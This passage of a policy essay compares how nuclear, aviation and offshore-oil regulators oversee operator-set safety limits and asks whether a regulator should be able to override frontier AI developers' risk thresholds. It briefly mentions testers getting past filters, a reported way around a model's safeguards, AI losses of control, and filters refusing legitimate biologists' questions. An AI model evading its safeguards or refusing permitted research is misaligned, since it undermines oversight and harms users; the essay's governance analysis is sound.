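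The company itself decides whether a change needs the NRC's permission, as the NRC (1997) explained when its staff were considering revisions to the rule. The company must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a brief report on its changes at least every two years, so the NRC may learn of a bad decision long after the company has acted on it.

This arguably happened at the San Onofre plant in California. The operator replaced the steam generators around 2010, relying largely on section 50.59. Tubes in the new generators wore out far faster than expected, one leaked in January 2012, and the operator closed the plant permanently in 2013. Critics argued that such a large change should have required a licence amendment.

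The NRC can also impose a stricter limit on a plant that is already licensed. Its backfitting rule normally requires it to show that the change would substantially increase safety and justify the cost, unless it is needed for adequate protection of the public. This gives licensed operators some security against officials who simply change their minds.

These rules may soon change. An executive order of 23 May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a package of 17 measures that covers the part of the code containing both sections, Power Magazine reported. The NRC said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up reactor construction. The order also called for stringent thresholds for design changes during construction,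 according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. It is unconfirmed whether a final rule has altered either section since July. The basic method seems likely to survive, because Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer route to a reactor licence, also requires technical specifications with operating limits.

### Britain's frozen operating rules

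Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has more choice over which limits to control. It attaches standard conditions to every site licence. Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify in it the limits that safety requires. The operator must follow these limits, called operating rules, at all times. ONR may specify which rules the operator must submit for approval.

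Once ONR has approved a rule, the operator may not change it without ONR's agreement. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, described this as freezing the rule and said that departing from an approved arrangement is an offence. ONR may revise or withdraw its approval under its *Licence condition handbook*.

For some years EDF, which operates Britain's power reactors, needed ONR's approval to change any rule that ONR had previously approved, however unimportant. In its *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016), ONR concluded that this made unnecessary work for both sides and decided to require prior approval only for changes with the highest safety significance. Inspectors could then spend more time on what mattered. ONR was overseeing a small fleet of reactors with one operator, which suggests that approving every change to every AI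 framework would be very hard.

ONR also tells its inspectors that operators should be able to measure a limit and understand it without complicated logic, and that limits should avoid vague qualifiers such as "approximately". One of ONR's example limits allows no more than one container of a given type in a particular glovebox. Inspectors should challenge rules that serve commercial targets instead of safety. Under separate ONR guidance, they also assess how the operator derived each limit from its safety case. Many commitments in AI frameworks would not meet these criteria for limits, including any promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

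### Aviation: a fixed target and a proposed method

Aviation regulators set how safe an airliner must be and let the manufacturer propose how to show it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in a rule amended by its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure is catastrophic if several people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

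The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory document, gives rough figures for probability terms such as "extremely improbable". Failures with worse effects have to be less likely.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Rough maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | May be "probable" | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | "Remote" | 1 in 100,000 |
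| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | 1 in a billion |

Engineers derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and engineers blamed roughly a tenth of these on aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures. Dividing the one per 10 million hours equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

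The target is demanding even for a large fleet. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 60,000 hours, they would fly 300 million hours in total, and a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would happen 0.3 times on average.

The FAA treats these figures as guidelines. A calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough, and the manufacturer must also justify its assumptions and data. The FAA advises manufacturers to seek early agreement on their methods. It recognises several industry standards, including some for fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

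Officials also accept that nobody can test every state of a complex system. For such systems, the manufacturer may rely partly on development assurance, which means showing that it specified, built and checked the system carefully enough to catch errors.

The manufacturer makes the first judgment about how severe a system's failure would be. If the failure would be catastrophic, the system must not depend on a single part, a restriction that does not apply if the failure would only be major. A lower classification can therefore save the manufacturer a lot of work, much as an AI developer can avoid safeguards by deciding that its model has not reached a threshold.

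### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies check much of their own compliance. At Boeing, for example, selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether designs meet its requirements, while Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but it depends on those engineers reporting problems to the agency.

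Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

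Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing used questionable mathematics to place the risk below the level that would have required at least two sensors. After completing a key safety assessment, Boeing also made a major change to MCAS that let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat the assessment before certification.

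The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. It did not seem to under Boeing's own severity classification, which shows that a decision about severity can hide a conflict with a requirement.

That decision rested on the assumption in federal guidance that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the committee conceded that no rule had required it to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the crews in the two crashes had not responded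 as Boeing assumed, a gap that its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). But the NTSB also noted that Boeing had based its assumptions on FAA guidance.

The committee found failures at the FAA too. A Boeing employee acting for the agency raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who answered thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

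Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and some of its language is harsh, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about what the FAA knew. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not flagged MCAS.

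The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but it approved a dangerous design without understanding it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake in Variant 1 of the test case. It could approve a threshold of 80% because the developer claimed in its summary that models below it were harmless, and never see the trial that suggested otherwise.

### Changes after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 until November 2020. The first safety issue that the FAA (2022) lists is the use of a single sensor, and the second is MCAS's repeated commands. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and limited how often MCAS could activate. This time, a board of government experts examined the hazard assessments closely. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board asked Boeing to explain how its assessments fitted together and accepted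 the final one, dated 25 August 2020.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with those employees can face penalties. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain safety findings. Two months later, the chairs of the House Transportation Committee were still pressing the FAA to carry out the law without delay (House Transportation Committee, 2021).

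Congress still let regulators delegate decisions to companies, but limited what a company may decide before officials have checked its assumptions. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer run its own biological tests only after a regulator had examined how those tests related to real attacks.

The FAA based its 2024 rule largely on older accidents and recommendations, although the rule is sometimes associated with the MAX. The agency wrote the ban on catastrophic single failures into the regulation, having already held in 1988 guidance that a single failure could not generally count as extremely improbable. The clearer wording helps only if the manufacturer recognises that a failure would be catastrophic.

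### Piper Alpha and the accepted safety case

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that workers had most probably restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system to prevent this, but its staff did not follow it properly.

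Cullen also criticised the Department of Energy, which both promoted oil production and regulated safety. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, and Cullen found the department's inspections too superficial to be a useful test of safety.

Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. It gave HSE responsibility for offshore safety and, in regulations made in 1992, required a safety case for every installation. Onshore chemical plants had been required to submit safety reports since the 1980s, but HSE did not formally accept or reject them. An offshore installation, by contrast, may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Existing platforms had until November 1995 to get their cases accepted.

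The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. That standard requires a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator chooses most of the measures, but HSE set a numerical limit for the refuge where workers shelter from a fire. The chance of the refuge failing within the time it is meant to last should not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, and should be lower where practicable.

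The operator of a new production platform must submit the safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating. It must then follow the accepted case, have any material changes accepted before making them, and thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years. California similarly requires AI developers to follow their own frameworks, but the offshore duty applies to a document that a regulator has already examined.

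### Norway's company-set criteria

In 1980, the Norwegian accommodation platform Alexander L. Kielland capsized, killing 123 people. Norway's offshore regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, supervises companies but leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. Under section 9 of the Management Regulations, each operator sets acceptance criteria for major accidents and pollution. The criteria must cover the people on the installation as a whole, the groups most at risk and the loss of the installation's main safety functions.

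An operator might decide, for example, that no group of workers should face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. The regulator can inspect and criticise the operator's analysis, and order the operator to correct breaches of the regulations. Operators also need the regulator's consent for steps such as starting up a new installation, but giving consent does not mean the regulator has approved every criterion.

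Norway does set some minimum safety levels. Under section 11 of the Facilities Regulations, an accident or natural force with an annual probability of at least 1 in 10,000 must not destroy a main safety function, such as keeping an escape route open or keeping the structure standing. If an operator calculated that a fire with a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year would block every escape route, it would have to strengthen the design, even if its own criteria allowed the risk.

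Frontier AI companies can similarly choose what level of risk they will accept, but without that minimum. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to Norway's system, but it sets no numerical limit above which a risk is unacceptable.

Two Norwegian researchers, Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven, criticised their country's approach in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (2012). They argued that an oil company's criteria will not generally serve society, because other people bear some of the losses from an accident. The argument seems stronger for AI, because an offshore fire mostly threatens the company's workers and property, while a biological attack aided by an AI model could kill people who had never used it.

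### Do acceptance regimes reduce accidents?

The evidence is suggestive but weak. The US national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people, found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission took this as a sign that regulation and safety culture mattered.

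The comparison does not show that acceptance caused the difference. "European waters" included Britain, where the regulator accepts safety cases, and Norway, where companies set their own criteria. American officials also had approval powers. They approved BP's drilling permits for the well. Four days before the explosion, they received its plan for temporarily sealing the well and approved it the same day. Most offshore deaths come from falls, lifting accidents and transport, and these may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe.

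Britain has had no offshore fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases. But such disasters were already rare. If one happened every 25 years on average, Britain would have about a 27% chance of going 33 years without one. Companies also improved their equipment over the same period, and Piper Alpha gave them a strong reason to be careful.

An accepted safety case does not ensure that a company maintains its equipment. In 2003, two workers died after a gas release on Shell's Brent Bravo platform, which had an accepted case. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 British installations and found widespread problems with the upkeep of safety-critical systems.

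Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft's long record meant it was safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. She also found few careful evaluations of whether safety cases work.

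A weak regulator can approve plans it should reject. A blowout at Australia's Montara oil field in 2009 released oil for more than ten weeks. The inquiry found that the local regulator had approved a drilling programme that did not follow sensible industry practice.

The inquiries offer better evidence about how approval fails than about how many lives it saves, and they do not show that acceptance is useless. Nobody has run a trial in which only some platforms needed acceptance, and major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether it prevents them. In several cases, the regulator had the necessary power but lacked information or did not examine the proposal properly.

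### Which conditions hold for AI

Records of past failures, agreed methods, expert staff and slow change made review workable in the older industries, though none of these conditions held perfectly. AI meets some of them better than others.

Aviation officials could derive their target from data on millions of flight hours. There is no comparable record of biological attacks assisted by an AI model, and a regulator should not wait for one. Koessler and her co-authors, who compared AI with other high-risk industries, distrust current risk estimates for AI. But safeguards fail much more often than catastrophes happen, and those failures can be counted. OpenAI has already told California how many losses of control it has had, and testers can count how often they get past a filter. A regulator could therefore set a numerical limit for containment failures sooner than one for biological catastrophe.

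Aircraft engineers share standards for analysing failures, and reactor operators cannot freely change an evaluation method, but AI developers have no agreed rule even for counting a model's refusals. The FAA described a deeper problem in its 2024 roadmap for using AI in aircraft. Its usual approach assumes that a designer can explain every part of a system, which is hard to apply to a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

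Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on both nuclear and AI safety, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that assessors need a defined setting in which a system will operate. An airliner has one, but the same general-purpose model may help a student and control a company's servers. Carpenter and Ezell saw a similar obstacle to drug-style approval, though the safety cases that Buhl and her colleagues propose would each cover only one stated setting.

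An AI regulator would need enough specialists to repeat the developer's most important tests, which takes far fewer people than inspecting a whole industry. The NRC employed well over 2,000 people in 2025, while the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, but the comparison is rough because the NRC oversees dozens of reactors and only a few companies build frontier models. A large agency can also misunderstand one important system, as happened with the 737 MAX.

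The technologies these regulators oversee change more slowly than frontier AI. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and was still approving versions of it fifty years later. A nuclear licence may last for decades. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on one hacking exercise in three months, and an offshore regulator's six-month wait would be twice that long. New reactor designs face a milder version of this problem, because officials want operating experience that a new design cannot have until somebody builds it.

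ONR's way of managing its own workload could also help AI regulators keep up with the pace of AI. A regulator could require permission for changes to only the few limits that matter most, such as the biological threshold, the test behind it and the rule for counting refusals. The developer could then improve its monitoring software without waiting for approval, but would need permission to replace the test or raise the threshold from 60% to 80%.

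## Should a regulator be able to override a developer's threshold?

People disagree about whether an AI regulator should have the last word on even the few limits that matter most.

The leading companies disagree too. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, but its proposal would not let the government's testers block a release. Eight days later, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to block releases.

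The argument for an override has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a developer sets a threshold too high, most of the people harmed will be outsiders.
2. Developers in competition gain from setting thresholds high.
3. Disclosure and later lawsuits do not remove that incentive.
4. A public body would choose a better threshold, or at least has a better right to choose one.
5. The public body should therefore have the last word.

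### Who bears the harm

Abrahamsen and Aven criticize letting oil companies set their own risk criteria, and the first premise extends that criticism to AI. Koessler and her co-authors cite it in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* in arguing that regulators generally have better incentives than companies to set thresholds, particularly if a company's activities impose costs on society.

A catastrophe would also hurt the developer through lawsuits and lost customers, so it has some reason to be careful. But its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly 17 times that valuation.

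Outsiders also lose if a threshold is too low. If a filter refuses a vaccine researcher's questions, she may lose months of work, while the developer loses only her subscription. A regulator that thought only about attacks would overlook this harm. The premise is therefore strong for rare catastrophes but weaker for abilities such as finding software flaws, which help defenders as well as attackers.

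### What competition does to thresholds

Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Its author, Dean Ball, had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote it in June 2026. Ball uses this point to argue against slow approvals, but it also explains why a developer might prefer a threshold that doesn't delay its model's release.

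Developers sometimes choose caution even when it slows their work. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Kahn reports, but a company can reverse such a decision whenever it likes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, which suggests they do not expect goodwill to be enough. Competition gives every developer a motive to set thresholds high, though that does not prove that any particular threshold is wrong.

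### Whether disclosure and lawsuits are enough

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would publish the government's test findings, explain how it had responded, and remain liable for severe harm. This approach is attractive because no official has to be right in advance.

However, disclosure helps only if readers can see what has changed, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts left out most of the material changes to their frameworks. Amodei supported California's disclosure law when the risks were still vague, but now thinks disclosure alone is not enough. Lawsuits may also fail, because victims of a biological attack would have to prove that the attacker had depended on the model, and the developer might not have enough money to compensate them.

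Even some sceptics of regulation are uneasy about leaving safety decisions to developers. The technology writer Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws industry by industry, but he doubts that a lab should decide alone whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor.

Disclosure and lawsuits probably work well enough for harms that happen often, that courts can trace and that companies can pay for. A catastrophe may have none of these features.

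### Expertise and legitimacy

The claim that a public body would choose a better threshold than the developer involves two separate questions: who knows most about what a model can do, and who is entitled to decide how much risk the public bears.

Suppose careful studies showed that a model scoring 68% raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The developer's scientists would probably be best placed to establish this, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the public should accept a tripled risk in return for faster drug research.

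Developers do not have all the relevant knowledge either. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems, because this testing takes expertise and access that no state can fully replicate. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about who might attempt an attack. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that controls at the developer can stop a dangerous ability before it spreads, but says the developer does not always know the local rules or the circumstances of a particular use.

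Fact and judgment are also hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI counted a model's refusals as successes, it was deciding how cautious to be, although it appeared to be only scoring a test. If a public body set only the acceptable level of risk and left all such choices to the developer, it would have less control than it seemed to.

In a 2024 survey of AI experts, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This gives some support to outside authority over thresholds, though a third party need not be a government.

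Most Americans also want someone other than AI companies to set standards. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, a vast majority favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A June poll that dealt more directly with government review found 68% support for a formal review process for advanced models, according to a brief radio report, 630 KHOW's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026).

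But people can support a review without supporting a veto, and as far as is known, none of these polls included a question about whether officials should be able to overrule a company's threshold. Americans are also unsure about the officials. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten think it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, yet 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI, and few think either party would do better than the other.

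A regulator therefore has the right to decide only if a law authorizes it to, it applies a published standard, and its decisions can be appealed in court. An official who acts on a hunch has little more right to decide than a company's board. Under those conditions, the argument supports letting a public body make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable, but it gives much less support to letting officials design the tests.

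### Ignorance and ageing rules

Opponents of an override argue first that officials know too little. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. Ball wrote that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI, and that senior officials had fired a qualified new head of CAISI within days. He also doubts that an agency on government pay scales could hire the best specialists. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, extends the warning to outside advisers, since lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible and computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal.

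A regulator can notice that a developer's conclusion goes beyond the evidence without knowing as much as the developer, but it has to see that evidence, which the FAA failed to do with the 737 MAX. The developer's greater knowledge is a good reason to give a regulator specialist staff and access to the evidence before giving it a veto. It would justify never granting the veto only if governments could not hire even a few dozen capable people.

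Rules can also go out of date quickly. Ball thought that a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own voluntary policy. He warns that with a fixed list of requirements, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. Legislatures usually cannot rewrite a law within weeks, as a company can its own policy.

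This is a strong argument against putting a 60% threshold in a statute, but a much weaker one against letting an official overrule a single threshold, since the official could use the latest evidence. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends a middle course, in which the law starts with broad principles under close supervision and adds detailed rules as knowledge improves.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, usually a developer. Public consultation on each change would reduce that influence but take time.

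### Delay and the advantage of size

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said a regulator would keep models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

A power to object would avoid the queue that prior approval creates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that companies already assess the risks of a large training run, so sharing the assessment with a government would take little extra work. That addresses the complaint about paperwork, but a company that must wait for a reply also loses sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August. If a new model added a tenth to that, a 30-day wait would cost the company about $530 million in revenue.

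Sacks is partly right about China. Its regulator already makes public chatbots wait for acceptance, but mainly because of concerns about the content of their output. An American developer could therefore face a delay over biological capability that a Chinese competitor would not. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank the two priorities.

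Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replies that his company tries to exempt smaller competitors. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would regulate only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, even with such exemptions, testing requirements act as a "tollbooth" when a growing company reaches the frontier.

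Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants face many safety rules. But so few companies build frontier models that a rule keeping out a single newcomer could noticeably reduce competition. Public funding for the tests would help, because the newcomer would then pay only for the delay.

### An approval as a shield

If a regulator approved a threshold and a model below it later helped an attacker, the developer would argue in court that the government had agreed to the threshold. This worry has a basis in American law, since the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's approval of a medical device blocked many injury claims under state law.

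The Court was applying a clause Congress wrote, so Congress could write a different one for AI. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. Ball, by contrast, suggests rewarding certification with some protection from liability.

An official approval might still sway a jury, whatever the statute said. This is less of a problem if the regulator can object but never formally approves, because its silence could just mean it was too busy to review the threshold.

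### Misuse of a veto

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made the fear that governments will misuse a veto more concrete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could use the models, so the company shut them down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

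The government's reason was that Amazon had reportedly told it of a way around the models' safeguards, which raised White House concern about China's access to Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). But the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

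The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser notes that some would call the June order retaliation, though his argument does not depend on that. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), however, argues that a licensing system for models could be constitutional. No court is known to have ruled on such a system.

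Rasser replies that the government acted this way without any review agency, using emergency powers and closed-door pressure. He wants a statutory agency with milder remedies and protection from industry and politicians. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

However, creating an agency would not remove the government's existing powers. A government that wanted to punish a company could still use export controls, and it would also have a veto. The law would need to make the new procedure the normal route and limit the exceptions.

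Refusing to legislate does not protect companies very well either. The executive order of June 2026 created no licensing power, yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished testing framework as a de facto licensing system. Under such a system, a company faces something like a veto without knowing the standard it has to meet.

### Powers short of a veto

Several narrower powers would meet some of these objections.

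An order to justify would make the developer explain its threshold and answer the regulator's criticisms. It would take little work, delay nothing and give a hostile official little power to misuse. It would work well against a developer that raised its threshold from 60% to 80% just before release, because the developer would have to give its reason while people could still react. But a developer with a poor reason could still go ahead with the release.

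A time-limited objection would let the regulator stop a release for a fixed period, perhaps 21 days, after which the developer could release the model unless a court had agreed to a longer halt. Anthropic suggests something similar for imminent catastrophic risks. The time limit restricts the harm an official's mistake can do. The law would have to forbid repeated objections on the same evidence, or the regulator could easily extend a three-week halt to six months.

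A floor would set a minimum level of protection for every developer. In the test case, it would be a cap on the score, such as 70% for any biological threshold. This deals with the competition problem directly, since no company could gain by setting a higher threshold, and officials could not easily use a general rule against one company. But a floor would become outdated faster than the other options, because the rule would have to specify the test as well as the score. Some cautious companies might also relax their thresholds to the legal limit.

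Anthropic describes another restriction, under which the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, or after the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. This would make political misuse harder, but would give outside evaluators much of the power. Developers might look for lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random.

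It seems worth letting regulators order developers to justify any threshold. A time-limited objection is better for disputes that cannot wait. A floor makes sense only where experts broadly agree on a test, and they do not yet agree on one for most of these risks.

### A hard case: an inconclusive trial

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. It tests a model by asking 40 volunteers to attempt harmless stand-in tasks. Six of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who don't. Two rivals will release similar models in three weeks.

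The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold because the trial found no statistically significant effect. The regulator replies that the success rate doubled. Both descriptions of the result are accurate. The standard 95% confidence interval for the model's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 40. The developer would need about 240 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 15% to 30%, and it probably could not recruit and test that many in three weeks.

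Both sides in this dispute have the same data and understand its limits. They disagree about what to do when the answer is unknown. The developer's greater expertise does not settle that, because it is a decision about how much risk the public should bear. The developer also has a strong motive to find the results reassuring because of its rivals' plans.

Officials have their own bias toward caution, because the public would blame them for an attack, but hardly anyone would blame them if researchers discovered a drug a year later than they might have.

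Stopping only this developer would achieve little if an attacker could use a rival's model instead. The regulator would have to treat all three companies alike, but it might have no power over a foreign one. If the foreign company's model were equally capable and had weak safeguards, stopping the others would also achieve little.

The June dispute was similar in that Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from a demonstration of the same technique. The Washington Examiner commentary *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) concluded that the country had no neutral way to settle such a standoff.

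Ordering the developer to justify its decision would not settle the hypothetical case, because the developer would publish its statistical argument and release the model. A 21-day objection period would end before the larger trial finished, although the regulator could use the time to combine the three companies' results if their trials were similar enough. A floor would help only if it included a rule for doubtful results.

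Legislators could write that rule in advance. Crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards rather than a ban, so the law could require developers to treat a model as over the threshold until a large enough trial showed otherwise. OpenAI already does something like this voluntarily. All three companies could then release on time with stronger filters, and the main drawback would be that those filters refused some biologists' legitimate questions. The law would also have to define "large enough", because a cautious official could otherwise remain unconvinced indefinitely.

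If no available filter worked, someone would have to choose between release and delay. A public authority has a better claim than the developer to make that choice, provided it publishes its reasons, applies the same standard to every developer and has to defend the decision quickly in court.
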